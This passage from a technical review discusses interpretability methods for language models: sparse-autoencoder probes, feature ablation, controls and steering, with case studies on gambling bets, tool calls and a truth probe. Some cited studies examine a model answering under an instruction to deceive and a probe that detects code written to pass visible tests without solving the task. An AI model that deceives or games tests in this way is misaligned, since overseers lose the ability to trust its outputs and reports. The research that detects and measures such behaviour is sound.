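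Penalising the weights doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with 64 channels, the weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalties raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty, but the classifiers still put large weights on an area with no signal. Converting the weights to patterns gave correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. A probe that uses only a few SAE features can have the same problem, because some of those features may be there to cancel noise.

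Neuroscientists who decode human choices apply this correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its decoder weights into patterns before comparing brain regions. It then uses only the size of each value, because the sign can depend on arbitrary details such as how the researchers coded the two choices.

Neither direction identifies a cause, however. A feature that merely responds to a low balance differs on average between bets and stops, so it appears in the difference of means. x₂ carries no signal but could still affect the model's choice. The table is compatible with two cases. If the later layers also subtract x₂ from x₁ to remove the noise, raising x₂ makes a bet less likely. If they get the signal from somewhere else, changing x₁ or x₂ has no effect on the choice.

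Knowing a feature's true direction wouldn't establish what the feature causes either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) considers SAEs whose decoder directions can be checked against known, true features. Even when every match is correct, the encoder may fail to activate an SAE feature when the true one is present, and changing the SAE feature may not have the effect its label implies.

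### Randomising the prompt

Randomised experiments are the usual remedy for confounding, and prompts are easy to randomise. In the gambling study, the instruction to set a goal raised the share of the balance staked by 0.050. If researchers assign the instruction at random, it caused the rise, unless the rise was due to chance. Suppose the instruction also raises a feature's average value by 2. That doesn't show that the instruction raises the stakes by raising the feature, because it could affect the feature and the bet separately.

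Dividing 0.050 by 2 suggests that each unit of the feature adds 0.025 to the share staked. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, and it is valid only if the instruction affects the bet through that feature alone. That assumption is not credible here, because an extra sentence in the prompt can change thousands of activation values. The feature might just respond to the word "target" while other activations change the bet.

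In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) showed that the causal conclusions an experiment supports depend on whether it relates brain signals to a stimulus or to a response. Experimenters can randomise a stimulus, such as a sound, so a brain signal that varies with it must be an effect of it. They can't randomise a response, such as a hand movement, so a signal that precedes and predicts the movement might cause it or might only share a common cause with it. A model's bet is a response in this sense, even if the researchers randomise every word of the prompt. The activation occurs before the model writes "bet", which rules out only that the written word caused the activation.

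The same framework provides a statistical test of whether the prompt influences the bet through a feature. If the prompt affects the bet only through the feature, then among decisions with the same feature value, knowing the prompt should not improve predictions of the bet. If the prompt affects the feature and the bet separately, knowing the prompt should still improve those predictions.

This test fails when the prompt determines the choice and the feature only copies it. Decisions with the same feature value then also have the same choice, so knowing the prompt adds nothing and the feature appears to carry the whole effect, even though deleting the feature would change no bets. The test can also reject a feature that does carry some of the influence, because the prompt still helps predict the choice whenever another route carries the rest.

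### What a decodable choice does support

Decoding a choice on held-out data shows that information about the choice is present at that layer and token. It also narrows the search for causes from the whole dictionary to a few dozen features worth testing.

Such candidates sometimes have large causal effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tested features associated with tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. In one combination, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average.

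Choosing features to test by gradient works better than choosing them by how well they predict the choice. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task by several methods and deleted each set on held-out prompts. In every combination of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than the sets chosen by correlation or probe weight.

The gap between predicting and causing also narrows near the output. Let x be the final activation vector after the model has rescaled it. The model's score for "bet" is u_bet · x and its score for "stop" is u_stop · x, where u_bet and u_stop are fixed lists of weights in the output layer. If it samples between these two words in the standard way, then

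p(bet) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_bet − u_stop) · x))

This is the logistic regression formula again, with u_bet − u_stop as the weights. With enough data that varies in every direction, the probe's weights approach u_bet − u_stop and correctly predict how adding a vector to x would change the odds of a bet.

Guo and colleagues divide a linear probe's error in predicting an intervention's effect into three parts: curvature in the model's response, influences that the probe leaves out, and a tendency for the size of the change to vary with the model's sensitivity to it. When the response is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, so only the omitted influences cause error. A probe on a single feature can therefore be wrong even at the last layer, as in the example of two features with identical values. Researchers also have little need for a probe at that layer, because they can read u_bet and u_stop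 from the model itself.

### A feature for cryptographic keys

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, give a clear example of a feature that predicts an outcome without controlling it. They tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 300 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. The researchers then compared the values of 24,576 SAE features at layer 8 between the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong.

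The feature that differed most had an average value of 10.3 on the failures and 0.2 on the successes. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys. None of the sentences concerned cryptography, but in 45 of them the object that changed hands was "the keys". The feature fired strongly on those and hardly at all on the rest. GPT-2 failed on 42 of these 45 and only 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first explanation was that the word activated the wrong concept, which then disrupted the model's choice of name.

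To test this, they deleted the feature at every token of the 45 sentences. If the feature caused the failure, accuracy should have risen towards the 93% that the model achieved on the other sentences. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. A difference of one answer isn't evidence that the deletion did harm, but the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for two out of 45 is about 15%, far below 93%, so the deletion didn't repair the failure.

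A logistic regression on the 100 features that differed most predicted failure with an AUC of 0.927, and one on the raw activations reached 0.929. The keys feature alone reached 0.839. Searching the sentences for the word "keys" would have done about as well, with an AUC of 0.838, because the word appears in 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes.

When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the sentences with five random seeds, the model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" sentences every time. The keys feature ranked first only with the original seed. The features that ranked first with the other seeds had all been among the top five in the original run, where the ten highest-ranked features had nearly equal effect sizes. A group of features probably responds to the same word.

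Moghadasi and Ghaderi mention three possible explanations and don't choose between them. The word may cause the failure by another route, with the feature as a side effect, or the damage may occur before layer 8. Several features may also carry the harmful signal together, so that deleting one makes no difference. Sensible next tests would be to delete the whole group at once and to measure the change in the model's score for the right name, since a count of correct answers can miss a partial effect.

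### Features for reasoning

A misleading label is easy to spot when a "cryptography" feature fires on a sentence about a shop, but much harder to spot when a "reasoning" feature fires on text that does contain reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features that earlier methods would have labelled "reasoning" in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026).

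Ma and colleagues first give a reason to expect an SAE to capture cues more readily than reasoning. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue, such as the word "wait", which adds 1 to the activation vector along a single direction. The reasoning itself varies between texts, and its contribution also has a length of about 1, but is spread over 100 other directions at about 0.1 each. A sparsity penalty on the sum of the feature values effectively subtracts a fixed amount from each value and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a value of 0.7, while nearly everything else disappears. By their formula, less than 0.3% of the squared length of the reasoning component remains. This is a simplified model of an SAE, but a decision to bet could be lost in the same way if it is spread over many directions while a phrase like "win it back" has its own.

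One study compared feature values on reasoning text and ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, it selected the 100 features whose values differed most, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into the ordinary text. Across 22 combinations, these words alone raised the values of 45% to 90% of the features, by amounts ranging from small to large.

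They took 248 of the features that had not responded and had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that made the feature fire at more than half its maximum, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept it below 5%. It found enough counterexamples to reject all 248 as reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

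The test is very strict, so the failure of all 248 features is weaker evidence against reasoning features than it looks. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, so a feature that tracked reasoning in 95% of ordinary text could still have failed. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, which a test of single features can't detect.

The more important limit of inserting words and measuring the feature is that this shows only what makes the feature fire, not what the feature does to the model's output. A feature that fires on "wait" might still lead the model to check its work, and a feature that passed every test for detecting reasoning might have no effect on the answer.

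In a small experiment in the other direction, Ma and colleagues added twice the maximum value of each of three features to the activations of Gemma 3 12B and tested the model on two sets of hard questions. Some of the drops in accuracy were large, though they describe the results as minimal changes or degradations. On GPQA, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with the first feature, 20.2% with the second and 33.3% with the third. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so with the first feature the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Ma and colleagues don't report a test with a random direction of the same size, so the damage may not be specific to these features.

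## Removing features to see whether the choice needs them

Ablation means deleting a feature while the model runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the keys feature, but GPT-2's failures remained, and they could not determine why. The meaning of such a result depends on exactly how researchers remove the feature and what they compare the outcome with.

### Subtracting a feature's contribution

For a chosen set of features, the usual formula is

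x′ = x − Σ z_f d_f

where the sum runs over the features in the set. The model then continues from x′ instead of x. Everything else in the activation vector stays, including the part that the SAE failed to rebuild.

Some studies instead encode the vector, set the chosen values to zero, decode the result and put that in place of x. If e is the reconstruction error, x − x̂, the model then receives

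x̂ − Σ z_f d_f = x − e − Σ z_f d_f

This version deletes e along with the features. If the model bets less often afterwards, the loss of e may be the reason. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* avoids this problem by comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, so both runs lack e and differ only in the feature.

Subtracting a feature's contribution also differs from removing the whole component along its decoder direction, because decoder directions overlap. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and a value of 2, and feature B has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 5. Their contributions add up to (5, 4). Subtracting A's contribution leaves (3, 4), which still has a component of 3 along A's direction, supplied by B. Projecting out A's direction leaves (0, 4). If later layers use the component along A's direction regardless of which feature supplied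 it, the subtraction removes only 2 of the 5 units they use.

Removing a feature has no effect on a decision where the feature is inactive. If it is active on 10% of decisions, removing it can change at most 10% of the choices, however large its effect on those decisions. A study should report how often the removed features were active and at which tokens it removed them, because attention in later layers can retrieve the same information from earlier tokens.

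Zeroing a feature in the probe's input, by contrast, tests only the probe. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on SAE features of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to predict whether the next step of an agent's task needs a tool, such as a database lookup. They then set the highest-ranked features to zero and reran the probe. They say that this is evidence about the probe, and leave testing the effect on the model's own tool calls to future work. That test would need a somewhat different design. Their labels come from the correct next action in the dataset, so the probe predicts what the task requires rather than what the model will do. They also averaged the activation vectors of 32 tokens before encoding them, so the feature values don't correspond to any single token from which they could be subtracted.

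### What to compare a removal with

| Comparison | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| An equal number of random features | Removing any features would have done this |
| Features or directions that change the vector by as much | Any change of this size would have done this |
| A check that the output is still valid | The model can no longer do the task |
| Features ranked on one half of the data and removed on the other | The ranking fitted the quirks of particular prompts |
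| The plain reconstruction, where a study replaces the vector | The model missed what the SAE failed to rebuild |

The most common control is to remove a random set of the same number of features, but this is a weak control. If 100 of a dictionary's 16,384 features are active at a token, a random set of 16 contains 0.1 active features on average. Removing the random set therefore usually changes nothing, so almost any set of active features will look important by comparison.

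Better controls fire about as strongly as the features under test. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word. They drew random controls only from features whose average value when active was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. When a study removes many features at once, even this matching doesn't fully equalise the disturbance, because the features' decoder directions can add up or cancel. Researchers can compare the length of the vector they subtract between the tested and control sets.

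Checking for valid output is easy when the model has to answer with one of two words, but it shows little, because a model that answers "bet" to everything would pass. In a gambling study, it would help to also ask the altered model for its current balance, since it may still give a valid answer after losing track of the game.

### Sixteen features of a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues applied most of these controls to Gemma 2 9B as it judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. Their probe was a direction at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The probe decodes whether a statement is true, but the behaviour under test is the model's answer, which they measured by a margin, the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

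The 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary were ranked in two ways. Probe alignment is the absolute value of w · d_f, the dot product of the probe's direction and the feature's decoder direction. Gradient sensitivity is the average absolute gradient of the margin with respect to the feature's value. The two top-16 lists shared only 2 features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. Random lists would share about 0.02 and 2.4 on average, so the overlap is far above chance, but most of the features best aligned with the probe are not among those that affect the margin most by this gradient measure.

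To find 16 features that rank high on both counts, they took the overlap of longer lists. They also trained a mask that gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. Training fits the weighted sum of the values z_f (w · d_f) to the probe's score, with a penalty on the total weight. This selects features that contribute to the score on actual prompts, which depends on both how strongly they activate (z_f) and how closely their directions align with the probe's (w · d_f).

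| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the steepest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

(Averages over five seeds with 600 statements each. All answers remained valid.)

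In the table, removing the probe's whole direction flips more answers than removing any of the feature sets, so the model's answers do depend on that direction. The mask uses only the probe and the feature values, and removing its 16 features flips almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, which suggests that probes find the wrong thing. Only the ranking by alignment does badly, because it ignores how large the feature values are. Suppose w · d_f is 0.9 for feature P and 0.3 for feature Q, but P has an average value of 0.1 and Q an average value of 5. P then contributes 0.09 to the probe's score on average, and Q contributes 1.5. Ranking by alignment puts P first, though removing it would hardly change the activation vector.

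The gradient ranking has the same flaw. When the change is small, removing a feature alters the margin by roughly minus the feature's value times its slope, so removing a feature with a steep slope but a value near zero has little effect. Averaging the size of the slope also discards its sign, so the chosen set can contain features that push the answer in opposite directions. These two problems may explain why gradients did poorly here, although Guo and colleagues found them better than probe weights for choosing which features to delete.

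Tiwari and colleagues describe the most aligned features as readouts, meaning that they affect the probe's score but not the model's answers. This fits the comparison with the 16 features that are high in both rankings, since removing those shifts the score less and flips more answers. It doesn't fit the mask's features, which have the largest effect on both the score and the answers.

The sets have equal numbers of features, but removing them changes the activation vector by different amounts. Removing the most aligned features takes away 13.9% of the vector's length, and removing those high in both rankings takes away 5.7%. The smaller change flips more answers, so the size of the change can't explain the result. The paper gives no such figure for the mask. Because the mask favours features with high values, it probably removes more than 5.7%, and this larger change may account for some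 of its lead over the other sets.

The ranking could also have been overfitted to the test statements, so the researchers fitted the probe and both rankings on half of the 1,600 statements and tested the removals on the other half. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of probe-aligned features from outside the shared set and 1.0% for random ones. The order is unchanged, but the shared set leads by only 3.7 points. That is about 2.4 standard errors if the 800 statements are independent and the two sets' flips are unrelated, and it could be less because flips cluster by topic. The researchers didn't test the mask this way because it was trained on all the statements, but that training never used the model's answers, so it is unlikely to have inflated the flip rate much.

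Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements beforehand, so a disturbance that flipped both answers at the same rate would also have produced about eight times as many flips from "True" as from "False". 12.1% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4.4% of the "False" ones. This difference still suggests a shift towards "False", but the lower rate is based on only four flips.

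Removing the features lowered the model's accuracy under the deceptive instruction from 40.3% to 33.0%, so it did not make the model more honest either. The features seem to support the word "True", whether or not it is the right answer. Someone who looked only at their link to a truth probe might have expected the opposite effect, or expected the removal to matter only for true statements.

All these figures come from one model, one layer, one dictionary and one task, and the paper doesn't test whether ranking features by alignment fails as badly elsewhere. The ranking would do much better in a dictionary whose features all fired at similar strengths.

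### When nothing changes

Removing a feature that matters can leave every choice unchanged, and redundancy is only one possible reason. Features may also work against each other, the model may use information outside the dictionary, or the prompts may be poorly chosen.

Cho and colleagues measured redundancy for the simplest features they could find, those that fire on one word and its variants. With a feature for a single word, it is clear which output to check. They removed these features one at a time in six models and measured the change in each model's score for the feature's word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer, the score fell significantly more than with the matched controls.

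"Necessary" is, however, a strong word for most of these effects. Removing features that respond to ordinary nouns, about half of the total, lowered the score by an average of 0.063, which in a choice between two words would reduce a probability of 50% to 48.4%. For features that respond to numbers, the average drop was 0.522, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. Removing features in late layers also lowered the score far more than removing them in early layers. The damage from early removals appeared mainly in the layers that followed, so a test at an early layer that measures only the final answer may miss most of what a feature does.

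Cho and colleagues then checked how far the word dropped in the model's ranking of possible next words, as read from the same layer. With Llama Scope dictionaries, the word stayed within twice its earlier rank after removal for 96% to 98% of features. With Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models, the share was 62% to 71%. They call this recovery and conclude that Llama Scope's features are locally redundant. Because the ranking is read from the layer where the feature was removed, later computation cannot explain the recovery, and the rest of the activation vector must already have pointed towards the word. The criterion is lenient for a choice between two actions, because a fall from first place to second counts as recovery even though it would turn a bet into a stop.

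The paper attributes the contrast to how the dictionaries were trained. That is plausible, but the language models could also be responsible, because the paper tested Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other dictionaries only on other models. A null result for one feature in one dictionary is weak evidence about what another dictionary would show.

Removing features together is the usual way to handle redundancy, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how well the effects of single features predict the effect of a combination. For each prompt, they took the 16 features with the highest values, removed 384 subsets of them by subtraction and recorded a behavioural score each time. They fitted two formulas to the scores from 256 of the subsets and used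 them to predict the scores for the other 128. The first formula adds up a fixed effect for each feature, and the second also includes a term for each of the 120 pairs of features.

The case of two features where the model uses only the larger value shows what a pair term can do. Let A and B be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is removed, and let the model's score for betting be 4 times the larger of the two, minus 1. Then

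score = −1 + 4A + 4B − 4AB

With both features present, the score is 3. Removing either one leaves it at 3, but removing both lowers it to −1. Adding the effects of the two single removals would therefore wrongly predict no change. The −4AB term cancels the second feature's contribution when the first is already present.

In practice, the simple formula did very well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual scores across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, such as copying a word or matching a verb to its subject. Pair terms improved all 18 and raised the average to 0.996, but 200 features like those in the gambling probes would have 19,900 pairs. SAE features also added up better than arbitrary directions spanning the same part of the activation vector. These results are encouraging for studies that can test only a few features at a time, with two qualifications.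 The study fitted its formula to subsets of many sizes, with half the features missing on average, so it didn't rely on removing one feature from an otherwise intact vector, which is the test that fails in the example above. It also used the most active features of each prompt, which may have little to do with the behaviour.

Features can also cancel each other's effects. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features that ranked high on both lists, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126 because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. Removing all 126 at once would have made these features seem much less important than they are. It is safer to remove features in steps and record the model's scores at each step.

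Removing features also leaves untouched whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Tiwari and colleagues found such a case with a probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The probe's score splits exactly into two parts:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

The gap in score between honest and cheating code averaged 3.84, of which 1.00 came from the reconstruction and 2.84 (74%) from the reconstruction error. Removing the 50 features chosen by a mask flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it read the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it read the full vector. Because the test measured the probe's predictions and not the model's behaviour, it can't explain why the model cheats. It does show how a researcher could remove every feature that seems to matter and leave most of the signal in place. Computing the split takes a few minutes and should come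 before any ablation. This check may be most needed for Gemma's slot machine bets, because the raw activations still predicted bets in new states when the features barely did.

A result also needs careful interpretation when removing the chosen features has no more effect than removing random ones. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network of 27 million parameters that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. The network repeatedly revises two sets of activation vectors, one fast and one slow. It isn't a language model and doesn't write out any reasoning. Linear probes were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, but projecting out the probes' directions did no more harm than projecting out random ones. The researchers then trained SAEs and compared the effect of removing the 50 features with the highest values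 to that of removing 50 random features.

| Change in the main score, in percentage points | Top 50 features | Random 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, cells correct | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles), colours correct | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Sudoku, network trained from scratch | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| Sudoku, trained with gradients through every step | −29.64 | −29.63 |

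The loss of the reconstruction error may explain these results more simply than Rodrigues and Kang's conclusion that the network spreads its computation over many features, none of them privileged. They replaced the activation vector with the edited reconstruction and compared the outcome with the untouched network, so both columns include this loss. If it alone caused the 29.6-point drop, the columns would match even if none of the 100 features had any effect. The near-identical figures in the last row and the equal small gains on ARC-AGI-2 seem more likely to come from a shared cause than from two different sets of features that happen to matter equally. A run with the unedited reconstruction would distinguish between these explanations.

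The comparison between the columns is still valid, and it shows that the most active features matter no more than random ones. But high activation is a poor reason to expect a feature to matter. The researchers didn't rank features by how well they predict the solution or how much they affect it, so a better-chosen set might still matter more than a random one. They list other rankings as future work.

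Wiping the whole activation vector is a useful benchmark for null results. If wiping everything at a site changes nothing, a null result for individual features there is uninteresting, because the relevant information must be elsewhere. In the same study, wiping the slow vectors at every step lowered Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 points, so the network clearly needed something in them.

The choice of prompts can also hide an effect, because ablation only tests features that are active. Suppose a model bets by default and stops only when a "too risky" feature fires. Removing features from the decisions where it bets would find nothing, since no feature is producing the bet. Removing them from the decisions where it stops would reveal the feature. Tool use in Qwen3-8B seems to work this way. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the model coding tasks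 with the usual tool-calling instructions. The average probability of a tool call was 0.85 with a neutral request, but 0.004 when they asked the model to discuss or analyse the code. They trace the drop to features that mark a tool as unnecessary. A study of choices should therefore remove features from both kinds of decision.

### Removals that changed what a model did

An early success came from a learning task. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it chose left or right twice and then received a reward. It played 30 rounds in a row and could see the earlier ones in its prompt. Its choices resembled those of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimated value Q for each action in each state and corrects it after every move by a share of the temporal-difference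 error:

δ = r + γ · max Q(next state) − Q(current state, chosen action)

Here r is the reward, the maximum is over the actions available next, and γ discounts later rewards. If the model predicts 5 points from its final move and gets 8, δ is 3.

The researchers trained SAEs on activation vectors from the game and looked for features whose values followed δ. The strongest correlation was 0.58, for a feature in layer 34 of 80. When they set that feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature with the weakest correlation to zero did not make its choices look less like Q-learning. Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction, so the information missing from the reconstruction can't explain the difference between them.

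That control doesn't rule out other explanations, because a feature unrelated to δ may also have been mostly inactive. A stricter comparison would have used a feature that activated as strongly but tracked something else, such as the round number. The SAEs were also trained only on this game, so the feature might not exist in SAEs trained on broader data.

In another task, Llama had to predict the next step of a random walk on a network of 15 points. Several next steps are always possible, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time. Setting one feature in layer 64 to zero lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Features in the following layers soon tracked δ as well as before, so the model had either kept the information elsewhere or computed it again. The drop in accuracy shows that a signal can reappear after a removal without the behaviour recovering.

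For tool use, the clearest evidence comes from subtracting a direction from the activation vector. Gong and colleagues wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept pairs where Qwen3-8B called a tool for one and answered in text for the other. For 300 pairs, they computed the difference between the two layer-24 activation vectors at the last prompt token, then averaged these differences. Subtracting this difference-of-means direction stopped every tool call on 200 held-out prompts.

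That result is somewhat expected, because the subtraction moves the average vector for "call a tool" onto the average vector for "answer in text", and the held-out prompts came from the same templates. A harder test used the same direction on recorded customer-service conversations of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools available. The subtraction stopped 36.7% of tool calls, compared with 1.5% for a random vector of the same length. On requests that implied a need for a tool without any verb asking for action, the subtraction stopped 93.1% of tool calls.

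In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues attribute tool calls in Qwen2.5-3B to a small set of individual features that appeared during reinforcement learning.

Gong and colleagues conclude that their direction is necessary for tool calls, but they subtracted a fixed vector instead of ablating the direction. This removes the same amount from every prompt's vector, however much of the direction it contains, and can push the model past neutral towards answering in text. Even a direction the model rarely uses could seem necessary if subtracting enough of it blocks the call. Projecting the direction out, as Tiwari and colleagues did with the truth probe, would remove only the amount each vector contains.

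## Adding or swapping activations to see whether the choice changes

Removing a direction tests whether a choice depends on it. Adding a direction tests whether it can change the choice. Swapping in activations from another run tests whether the difference between two situations passes through a particular part of the model. A direction can predict the choice well and still fail these tests, or pass them while playing little part in the model's ordinary decisions.

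### Steering and its dose

Steering changes the activation vector at a chosen layer from x to

x′ = x + α · v

where v is the direction and α is the dose. Researchers run the model on the same decisions at several doses, including zero and some negative ones, and record the choices along with the share of replies that are still valid. They then repeat the runs with random vectors of the same length as v. A graph of the choices against α is called a dose curve. If v pushes the model towards betting, positive doses should produce more bets than no steering and negative doses fewer.

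Dose curves are rarely straight. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, through 50 tasks. The model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user a question. One direction was meant to make it more autonomous:

| Dose | Questions to the user per task | Other tool calls per task | Tasks with no tool call at all |
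|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

(Asking the user counts as a tool call.)

At a dose of 2, the model mostly stopped asking questions and started acting. At a dose of 5, it asked no questions, but only because it no longer called any tools. Someone who counted only questions would have rated the model as most autonomous at a dose of 5. A gambling study that scored unreadable replies as "no bet" could make the same mistake and conclude that any strong enough vector makes the model cautious.

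The effect also depends on which tokens researchers add the vector to. Yap detected no effect when adding the autonomy direction only while the model was writing. Adding it only while the model read the prompt raised the other tool calls from 0.30 to 1.16 per task at a dose of 2. Yap concludes that this model decides whether to ask or act before it starts writing. That is plausible, but adding a vector at every prompt token also changes how the model reads the task, so the result doesn't show at which token the model decides.

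The same dose α can add vectors of very different lengths, because it multiplies directions of different lengths. The autonomy direction has length 10.6 and a similar direction for deference has length 28.5, so a dose of 2 adds a vector of length 21 for autonomy and 57 for deference. Steering reports should state the size of the added vector relative to the activation vector, or relative to the natural difference between the two kinds of decision.

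### Turning a sparse probe into a direction

A probe on SAE features has one weight per feature, which is not something a researcher can add to an activation vector. The decoder converts the weights into a readout direction:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k

Suppose feature A has a weight of 0.9 and the decoder direction (1, 0), and feature B has a weight of −0.8 and the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum of the directions is v = 0.9 × (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.42, −0.64). Adding v has the same effect on the reconstructed vector as raising A's value by 0.9 and lowering B's by 0.8.

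Yap steers by adding v because the SAE uses TopK. Raising a feature inside the SAE has no effect if the feature still falls outside the K largest, but a researcher can add v at any strength.

The conversion has two drawbacks. A negative weight on an inactive feature pushes the vector as if that feature's value were below zero, which never happens in ordinary use. Decoder directions also overlap, so in the example v has a component of only 0.42 along A's direction, even though A's weight is 0.9.

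A more serious problem is that probe weights need not reflect how much a feature's value changes between choices, and neither does the alignment ranking in the truth-probe study. Suppose feature P has a weight of 2 and its average value differs by 0.05 between bets and stops, while feature Q has a weight of 0.1 and differs by 3. The readout direction contains 20 times as much of P's decoder direction as of Q's. If each decoder direction were instead weighted by the difference in average values, the resulting vector would contain 60 times as much of Q's direction as of P's. The two vectors could have very different effects, although they are built from the same features.

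### Three directions in the gambling study

Lee and colleagues compared three directions on the slot machine task. The first was a difference-of-means direction between bold and cautious bets, built from the model's own bets. They removed the confounds from the share staked, as they had for the probe, and ranked the rounds by the remainder. They then subtracted the average activation vector of the lowest quarter from that of the highest quarter. They used only prompts without the goal-setting instruction and excluded the 500 games used to evaluate the interventions.

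The second was the readout direction of the sparse probe for betting aggression, mapped through the decoder. The third tracked the balance and the round number, to check whether the other directions worked by making the model act as if it had more or less money.

The researchers added each direction at each of six consecutive layers, 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in Llama, for every token in the prompt and the model's output. Doses ranged from −3 to +3, with one unit equal to 3% of the median length of the activation vectors at that layer. The model made 200 decisions at each dose, with the same game situations and random seeds across doses. For comparison, the researchers also added random directions of equal size, 20 in Gemma and five in Llama. In a separate test, they removed each direction by projecting it out.

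| Direction | Gemma: change in share staked per unit of dose | Gemma: distance from random directions, in standard deviations | Gemma: change when removed | Llama: change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the model's bets | +0.046 | 4.42 | −0.037 | −0.052 |
| Sparse readout | +0.008 | 0.76 | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| Balance | +0.007 | 0.65 | +0.046 | −0.006 |

Only the direction built from the bets passed both tests. Removing it lowered the average share staked from 0.066 to 0.028 on Gemma (p = 0.0000004) and from 0.211 to 0.159 on Llama (p = 0.012). On Llama, adding it at a dose of +3 raised the share to about four standard deviations above what random directions produced. Adding the sparse readout direction had an effect within the random range on both models, and removing it had no detectable effect. Removing the balance direction made Gemma bet more, which suggests it normally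 lowers Gemma's bets.

The average share evidently counts stopping as a bet of zero. The smallest allowed bet is $5, or 5% of the starting balance, so Gemma's average could hardly have fallen to 0.028 otherwise. The effective direction may therefore change how often the model bets, how much it bets, or both.

### What the gambling result supports

A direction that reads risk can apparently also move the bet, although Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction that reads risk differs from the one that sets the stake. In a test reported in their appendix, they fitted a ridge probe for the same label to the raw activations and steered Gemma with it in the same layers. The share staked rose from 0.034 at a dose of −2 to 0.206 at +3, a slope of 0.033 per unit. They ran no random directions for this test, but the figures in the table imply that the slopes of random directions in the main Gemma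 experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.010, so a slope of 0.033 would be roughly three standard deviations from theirs. The failure to move the bet seems specific to the probe on sparse features, as the appendix says.

On Gemma, the comparison was also somewhat unfair to the sparse readout. The researchers fitted it at layer 22 and copied it into layers 16 to 21, where the same information may lie along different directions. The direction built from the bets had a separate version for each layer. This difference doesn't explain the result on Llama, where they refitted the sparse probe at every layer of the window and still found no effect.

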